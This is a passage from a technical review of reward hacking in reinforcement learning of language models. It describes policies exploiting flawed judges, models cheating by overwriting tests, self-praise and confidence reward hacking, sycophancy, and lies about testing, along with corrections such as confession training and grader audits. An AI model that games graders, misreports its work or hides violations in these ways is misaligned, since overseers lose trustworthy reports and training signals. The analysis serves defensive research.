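A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not reliably predict whether the policy would exploit it. One judge had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and wrong answers) of 97.9%, yet the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. Developers had fine-tuned that judge from a model with a balanced accuracy of 93.3%. The original model accepted fewer of the worthless answers, and the policy exploited it in one of three runs.

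Exposure also predicted when exploitation would begin. Across the 12 runs, the starting step was almost exactly inversely proportional to exposure, so doubling a pattern's exposure roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began. By then, each of these patterns had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times. In the six runs with two patterns, exploitation began at about two-thirds of the predicted step, which was still within the range the researchers had recorded in advance.

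This result bears on the choice between the two growth equations. With the squared factor, the time a rare habit needs to spread is roughly inversely proportional to its starting share. Under the replicator equation, this time depends on the logarithm of the starting share, so halving the share adds only a fixed delay. Lyu and colleagues also tried a logarithmic predictor, which matched the order of the starting times somewhat less well than exposure did. That favours the squared form only weakly, because the comparison covers 14 takeovers from three starting policies.

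### Why exploitation began only on hard prompts

The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the 21 main runs that combined hard problems with planted patterns, and in none of the 12 runs on easy problems. Before training, the model solved each hard problem once or twice in eight attempts and each easy one five to seven times. The judges accepted the same share of worthless answers on both sets, 14.7%.

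The difference comes from H, the average reward of the policy's other answers. With pass/fail rewards, G is 1 and C is 0, so the threshold for f is H. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19–23% of all answers on hard problems and 61–67% on easy ones. A worthless answer that passes half the time therefore scores above average on hard problems and below average on easy ones.

Group normalization increases the contrast between hard and easy problems. In groups of eight, a rewarded answer had an advantage of about 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones, so each accepted trick counted about 2.6 times as much on hard problems. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the ratio would still have been about two.

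In four further runs, the researchers blocked one pattern and predicted which of the rest would come first. The same rule explains their one wrong prediction. The pattern with the highest remaining exposure passed 30% of the time, but the judge was already accepting 26% of the policy's answers, so the pattern barely beat the average and never spread. Exposure measures how many rewards a pattern will receive, but the policy moves towards the pattern only if it earns more than the policy's other answers.

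The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, which might account for some of the gap.

### Later takeovers

A policy sometimes exploits another flaw after the first. Six of the runs had a second takeover, and in all six the judge accepted the later pattern more often than the first. In three of them, the later pattern had replaced the first by the end of training, even though its exposure had been much lower at the start.

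Once the first pattern makes up most of each group, the average reward rises to that pattern's acceptance rate. Another pattern can then become more common only if it passes more often and the policy still produces it. In one run, the policy had already stopped producing a pattern with a higher acceptance rate, so the first pattern remained dominant.

If deception develops in the same way, a policy would start with the lies it already tells often and later move to lies that fool the grader more reliably. A developer who studied only the early lies could underestimate the later ones.

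Lyu and colleagues' evidence mostly concerns tricks that make no claim. Some of the patterns falsely claim that a missing answer is correct. But several judges accepted a stray symbol just as readily, so it is unclear whether they accepted those patterns because of the claim or simply malfunctioned.

### Behaviours too rare to start

Without planted examples, the flaws were harmless for as long as Lyu and colleagues trained. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original model matched any of the 14 patterns. Even if the judge had accepted all of them, exposure would have been about 0.03 rewards per update, and no pattern in the main runs took over from a starting exposure below 1.92. In one run from the original model, only 5 of the 76,800 answers written over 300 updates matched a pattern, and exploitation never began.

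"Too rare" here means too rare for a run of that length. Extending the fitted relationship to an exposure of 0.03 gives a wait of roughly 10,000 updates, but this extrapolates far beyond the data, so the estimate is rough. Still, a much longer run or a larger batch could find flaws that a short test misses.

Earlier training can also make a rare behaviour common enough to spread. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa et al., 2026) that gave models tasks where they could cheat by overwriting the tests. Six models first learned from another model's solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Two of eight models without this earlier training also learned to cheat, but their true performance levelled off.

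The experiment used too few models to show that the examples made cheating more likely, but they may have made it more damaging in the models that cheated. Filtering the solutions by true performance, so that the models never saw the cheating, removed the inherited behaviour.

Lyu and colleagues' results with planted patterns suggest that dose has a similar effect. In their 24 core runs, patterns at 0.3% of the fine-tuning examples never took over. Patterns at 1.2% did so in 2 of 112 cases, and patterns at 4% in 7 of 112. The trend narrowly missed statistical significance. Both experiments concern tricks and cheating, but they suggest that a few dishonest reports in earlier training data could also matter if a later grader rewards them.

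### Features that take longer to exploit

Even a feature that the grader reliably rewards can take a long time to spread. In CHERRL, a training environment where Wang and colleagues gave a bonus for chosen features, exploitation began between step 68 and step 478. They counted exploitation as starting once the bonus had clearly raised the total reward and the feature had become common among top-scoring answers.

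They also measured how each feature related to real success during the first 60 steps. An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones, and a ratio below 1 means it was less common.

| Rewarded feature | Task | Odds ratio | Exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | Health questions | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Specific words | Health questions | 0.91 | Step 91 |
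| Specific words | Following instructions | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Fixed format | Following instructions | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Self-praise | Health questions | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Self-praise | Following instructions | 0.53 | Step 478 |

The policy never exploited the bonus for blessings on the instruction task or for the fixed format on health questions. Wang and colleagues suspect those features were too rare in those tasks for the policy to find in time.

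Self-praise comes closest to deception, because it can make a false claim about the answer's quality. It was also the slowest to spread. Early in training, the policy praised itself more often in bad answers than in good ones, so the reward for real quality worked against the bonus. This is the same effect as a negative conditional advantage. Features with lower odds ratios still took longer to spread when the bonus was larger or smaller. But six runs can't separate the effect of the odds ratio from other differences, such as how often the policy produced each feature at the start.

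Because of this delay, a 300-step trial would have revealed the problem with words and blessings but missed self-praise on both tasks. Once exploitation began, it spread quickly for every feature except the fixed format, which the model had difficulty producing even when asked. False claims that mostly accompany bad answers might show the same long delay. A confident tone usually accompanies good answers, so it might spread much sooner.

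### Alternating with an oracle

A developer can lower f by using a better grader on some training steps. Egashira and colleagues tested this on their arithmetic task by alternating between a flawed grader and an oracle. When a flaw had caused a plateau, using the oracle on every tenth step was mostly enough to restore learning, though with a delay. When a flaw had caused a collapse, using the oracle on every tenth step only slightly slowed the collapse, but using it on every second step prevented the collapse.

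The threshold for f gives a rough explanation. The questions did not indicate which grader would be used, so the policy could not limit its tricks to the flawed one. With the oracle on every tenth step, answers that contain "python" and are almost always wrong earn about 0.9 on average. Honest attempts start at about 0.2 and reach 0.9 only near the end of successful training, so the trick earns more until then. With the oracle on every second step, the trick earns about 0.5, and honest attempts earn more once the policy gets more than half of the sums right.

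This calculation would not apply if the oracle had graded only a kind of question that the policy could recognize. The policy could then learn to answer those questions honestly and use the trick on the rest, much as the therapy chatbot learned to treat users who liked red differently from those who liked blue.

In most cases, even when the oracle was used often, the policy learned to include the rewarded feature alongside correct working, and the flawed grader came to accept nearly every wrong answer. An honest attempt that is correct with probability p earns an average reward of p from either grader. If the policy adds the rewarded word without changing the working, it still earns p from the oracle but gets a full reward from the flawed grader. Because the oracle's reward is unchanged, C equals H and the threshold for f drops to zero.

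A false claim added to honest work can have the same advantage. The earlier agent, for example, fixes a bug but lies about testing the fix on a second operating system. An oracle that checks only whether the bug is gone would keep the agent fixing bugs correctly, but it would give the same reward with or without the lie, so any other grader that gave credit for the extra test would still reinforce the lie.

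## Which corrections fit which errors

An oracle that graded every answer would remove all of these errors, but developers can rarely get one. Each of the more practical corrections relies on an assumption about how the grader goes wrong. If that assumption is false, the correction may do nothing or make the error worse.

### Rescaling rewards for random errors

If a developer knows the grader's acceptance rates for good and bad answers, a and b, a simple formula cancels random errors on average:

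corrected reward = (observed reward − b)/J

For the grader that accepts 80% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, J is 0.5, so the corrected reward is 1.4 for a pass and −0.6 for a fail. A good answer then earns 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1 on average, and a bad one earns 0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0. These are the same rewards an error-free grader would give.

The formula doesn't identify which verdicts are wrong. Subtracting the group mean cancels b, so the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/J. This helps under a KL penalty because it restores the size of the rewards relative to the penalty. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, a grader with a J of 0.1 left 27% of answers bad, and the correction would reduce that to 0.005%. But it would also multiply the advantages from wrong verdicts by ten.

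GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the multiplication, so El Mansouri and colleagues either skip the division or divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that error-free rewards would have had. They get the estimate by subtracting the variance that comes from grading errors from the variance of the corrected rewards.

In the tests with artificial errors and no division, the correction raised accuracy at every error rate, but the share of lost accuracy it recovered varied. Qwen3-4B rose from 24.87% to 31.58%, recovering about a quarter of what it had lost to the errors. Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.04% with mild errors and the correction, compared with 65.69% with no errors. Removing errors can't by itself raise accuracy above the error-free level, so part of that gain must have another cause, perhaps the larger updates.

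With real reward models, the correction added up to 6.7 points on maths, but the smaller gains may reflect variation between runs. With GRPO, Qwen3-0.6B scored 76.47% without correction and 79.12% with the full correction. It scored 72.82% when the researchers corrected the rewards but divided by the corrected rewards' standard deviation. The paper's argument implies that this version should leave GRPO's advantages unchanged, so the 3.65-point drop is probably variation between runs, and it is larger than the 2.65-point gain from the full correction.

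Gupta and Joshi describe a variant by Cai and colleagues (2025) that needs only the false-negative rate, m. An algorithm can do this by weighting each pass by m and each fail by −(1 − m). Good answers then get an average weight of (1 − m)m − m(1 − m) = 0, and bad ones get bm − (1 − b)(1 − m) = −J, so the average update still moves the policy away from bad answers. Cai and colleagues estimated m during training by having a small model recheck about 10% of rejected answers. The method raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the grader rejected correct answers because of their format, but it added only 1.2 to 2.8 points with real graders.

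More computing power may not substitute for correction. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that small Qwen models trained with artificial grading errors stayed less accurate than models trained without them, even with many more sampled answers per prompt.

### Errors in the answer key

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested a kind of error that rescaling can't fix. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems whose answer keys contained the model's own earlier mistakes. They took the keys from an existing dataset and removed the 16.4% of supposedly wrong answers that were unusable, mostly because they were right. Trained only on wrong keys, the model scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than with correct keys. It also earned 149% more reward, because it was rewarded for mistakes it already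 tended to make.

Zhu and Kang tested Cai and colleagues' correction with half the answer keys wrong. Although they gave it the true error rates, it did not consistently improve on plain GRPO. All five algorithms they tried scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct keys.

For example, suppose that on one question 30% of the policy's answers are right, 40% give the wrong answer that the key lists as correct, and 30% are wrong in other ways. The grader accepts none of the right answers and four-sevenths of the wrong ones, so J on this question is about −0.57. On an equally hard question with a correct key, J is 1. If the two kinds of question are equally common, the average J is about 0.21, and the correction multiplies the advantages on both by about 4.7, which strengthens the reward for the wrong answer in the key. The multiplier for the first question should be negative, but a developer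 who knew that could fix the key instead.

Repairing the labels is the better remedy. Zhu and Kang checked 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Training on the corrected set improved accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points across five models. Models trained on the original set with Cai and colleagues' method scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than those trained on the corrected set.

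Faulty unit tests need repair for the same reason. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* notes that they accept the same wrong programs every time. But the repairs need checking. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) found that 61.9% of repair tests written by a language model rejected the reference solution. Such tests would replace false positives with false negatives. Running each new test on both the reference solution and the wrong program catches them. With this check, Rajan produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes that the original tests had rewarded in one coding agent's training data.

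### Retraining graders and adding more of them

A model judge can learn to reject tricks that used to fool it. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, searched for short strings that made judges accept wrong answers, then fine-tuned the judges to reject them. To test the result, they trained a small Qwen model with GRPO on 500 maths problems, using ten random seeds each for the original and retrained judges. Each run produced 8,000 answers, of which the original judge wrongly accepted 655 on average and the retrained judge 42. A few extreme runs inflate the original judge's average, and Gupta and Joshi give medians of 168 and 40. Five of the runs with the original judge collapsed into mostly empty answers, as mentioned earlier. No run with the retrained judge had a comparable surge in false positives, although the search had looked for short strings, not empty answers.

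A fresh search found new strings that fooled another retrained judge 12% of the time when its training examples were spread evenly over nine kinds of string, and 31% of the time when they were chosen without regard to kind. A separate search based on the retrained judges' outputs found none, so whether a developer finds such strings depends partly on which search the developer runs.

Empty tricks are easy to label as bad. But to retrain a grader against persuasive falsehoods, the developer has to know which claims are false, and the grader needs evidence that distinguishes them from true ones.

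Adding graders helps if they make different mistakes. If three graders independently accept a bad answer 30% of the time, all three accept it only 2.7% of the time. But Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading model judges were equivalent to about two independent votes. If every pair of judges has the same correlation ρ, n votes are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so ρ would be about 0.44 in that study.

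Shared mistakes do more damage in training than average error rates suggest. Suppose a tenth of bad answers contain a kind of invented citation that fools all three graders, and each grader independently accepts 22% of the other bad answers. Each grader accepts 30% of bad answers overall. Requiring all three to accept an answer cuts that to 11%, but answers with the invented citation still pass every time. If each grader independently accepts 80% of good answers, the same rule cuts the share of good answers that pass to 51%, which increases the advantage of answers with the invented citation over good ones.

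None of the judge-panel studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey tested panels in training. A grader that has different evidence, such as a program that runs the code, would probably add more than another model reading the same text.

### Scoring stated confidence

To correct a bias towards confident answers, a developer can ask the policy for the probability that its answer is right and score that number against the outcome. A scoring rule is proper if the policy gets its best expected score by stating the true probability. One proper rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract it from the usual reward:

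reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The policy therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating p as its confidence.

The table shows expected rewards when the best available answer has a 60% chance of being right.

| Answer | Correctness only | Brier score only | Both |
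|---|---|---|---|
| Best answer, states 60% | 0.60 | −0.24 | 0.36 |
| Best answer, states 100% | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| Deliberately wrong answer, states 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the Brier score alone, the policy earns the most reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer and reporting that it is wrong. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* calls this confidence reward hacking and shows that it can happen on practical datasets. Adding a reward for correctness doesn't always prevent it. With the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, the best answer in this example would earn 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, which is less than the deliberately wrong answer would earn.

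Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of those paragraphs. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.03 with the combined reward and 0.37 with a reward for correctness alone. Accuracy was about the same, at 62.1% and 63.0% respectively. Prompting the correctness-only model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its gap only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

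The benefit was smaller on six other datasets, where the gap was 0.21 with the combined reward, 0.46 with correctness alone and 0.40 before training. The model still sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers.

The method also depends on the grader's verdicts. If the grader makes random errors, the policy does best by stating the probability that the grader will accept the answer, b + pJ. With the grader that accepts 80% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, the policy would state 30% for an answer with no chance of being right. If a grader accepts 80% of uncheckable claims whether or not they are true, the policy learns to state 80% for all of them. The Brier score also applies only to the stated number, so a policy could state 60% while writing as if it were certain.

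Damani and colleagues checked answers against an answer key, so confidence could not mislead their grader. Their results concern overconfidence that might mislead users, not the grader.

### The smallest penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and sort the starting policy's answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. Let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of exp(r/β) over the two groups, where r is the reward. The end-point formula then gives

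final odds of agreement = starting odds × m₁/m₀

Subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing answer multiplies m₁ by exp(−λ/β). To keep the odds at their starting value, this factor has to cancel m₁/m₀, which gives

λ = max(0, β log(m₁/m₀))

If m₁ is smaller than m₀, training already reduces agreement and no penalty is needed.

Their Theorem 6 proves that this penalty gives the policy closest in KL divergence to the result of ordinary training, among all policies that agree no more often than the starting policy. The divergence has two parts, one for how often the policy agrees rather than corrects, and one for the mix of answers within each of those two groups. The penalty lowers every agreeing answer's reward by the same amount, so the mix within each group is the same as under ordinary training, and the second part is zero. The first part is smallest when agreement falls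 only to its starting rate.

A penalty based on average rewards could fail to stop training from favoring agreement. Suppose corrections all earn 0.6, while nine-tenths of agreeing answers earn 0.5 and the rest earn 1.2. Agreeing answers then average 0.57, less than corrections. But at β = 0.1, m₁/m₀, the ratio of average exp(reward/β) for agreeing answers to that for corrections, is about 41, so training would raise agreement from 10% to 82%. Subtracting 0.37 from the reward of every agreeing answer would keep agreement at 10%. At β = 1, the same rewards need no penalty.

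The penalty doesn't remove the sycophancy that the starting policy already has. Calculating a separate λ for each prompt is impractical, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single value that keeps average agreement from rising, though agreement could still increase on some prompts.

The developer also needs to know which beliefs are false and to detect agreement reliably, because an agreeing answer that the detector misses keeps its full reward. Shapira and colleagues warn that agreement can be implicit or take the form of selective framing, and that a policy may learn to exploit the detector's errors. They did not test the minimal penalty in training, but they cite an earlier study in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

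### Rewarding admissions separately

Hindsight feedback and credit for abstaining help with some claims that a grader can't check. For others, the model itself may be the best source of information. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025), OpenAI asks the model, after it has answered, for a full account of how well it followed its instructions. A grader rewards this confession only for honesty, and the confession doesn't affect the reward for the original answer.

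Scoring a confession separately from the original answer removes most of the benefit of hiding a violation. Suppose a confession earns 1 if the grader judges it honest and 0 otherwise. A model that broke its instructions can earn 1 through either an accepted admission or an undetected denial, so G and H are both 1 and C is 0. The formula for the break-even detection rate, from the section on penalties, then reduces to d* = φ, where φ is the share of true admissions that the grader rejects. Admitting the violation has the higher expected reward if the grader catches false denials at a higher rate than it rejects true admissions. If an admission also lowered the score on the original answer by half a point, the required detection rate would rise to φ + 0.5.

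A policy can still exploit errors in grading the confession. If a violation leaves no trace, the grader never catches the denial, so denying earns at least as much as admitting. A grader that accepts admissions too readily creates the opposite problem. Suppose it accepts 95% of admissions, true or false, but only 90% of true statements that the policy followed its instructions. The policy then earns the most by admitting to a violation every time, so its admissions carry no information.

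OpenAI relies on the assumption that admitting misbehaviour is an easier way to earn the confession reward than covering it up. Its results partly support this, especially for serious misbehaviour. GPT-5-Thinking often admitted to lies and omissions in its original answers, and training made its confessions modestly more honest. The assumption could fail if a policy got better at inventing cover stories.

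Confession training gives the developer a way to find out about deception in the original answer, but it doesn't remove the reward for that deception. Using confessions to lower the answer's reward would restore the model's incentive to deny the deception. Confessions also can't reveal mistakes the model doesn't know it made.

### Measuring a grader on the policy's own answers

To choose among these corrections, a developer needs to know which of the policy's bad answers the grader accepts. Accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to this, as several earlier experiments showed. Gupta and Joshi describe a grader that was far more accurate than a standard rule-based checker but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. Another grader rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. That comparison involved no training, so it is unclear whether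 a grader's rejection rate also falls as a single policy improves.

Before training, the developer can sample several answers to each prompt from the starting policy, grade them, and check a subset more carefully. For each kind of answer, such as confident errors or false claims of having run a test, the developer can then measure how often it appears, how often it passes, and how its average reward compares with that of other answers to the same prompt. The first two measurements give its exposure, and the third indicates whether training will favour it.

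Small samples can miss dangerous patterns. Zhu and Kang found no errors in the 100 verdicts they checked from their model judge, which shows only that its error rate was probably below 3%. In Lyu and colleagues' main experiments, one pattern took over after earning about two rewards per 256 answers at the start, the lowest starting rate of any pattern that took over. A developer would need to check about 400 answers for a 95% chance of seeing even one such reward.

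Audits of this kind have worked for unit tests. Gupta and Joshi report that 16 sampled programs per task were enough to predict where weak tests would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the wrongly rewarded cases.

Testing a grader with only the starting policy may miss errors that a stronger policy could exploit. Rajan asked language models to write wrong fixes that would pass the tests on 49 real software tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of them and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. A developer can therefore test the grader with a stronger model too, and repeat the measurements as training proceeds. The accepted answers also need checking, because when Sonnet 5.5 worked without seeing part of the reference solution, 31% of its supposedly wrong fixes that passed were the reference solution itself.

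For deceptive reports, the careful check has to use evidence that the training grader doesn't have, such as the full record of an agent's commands. If the training grader accepts true and false reports equally often, the grader needs that record too, because the correction for random errors divides by J, the difference between those two acceptance rates, which would be 0.
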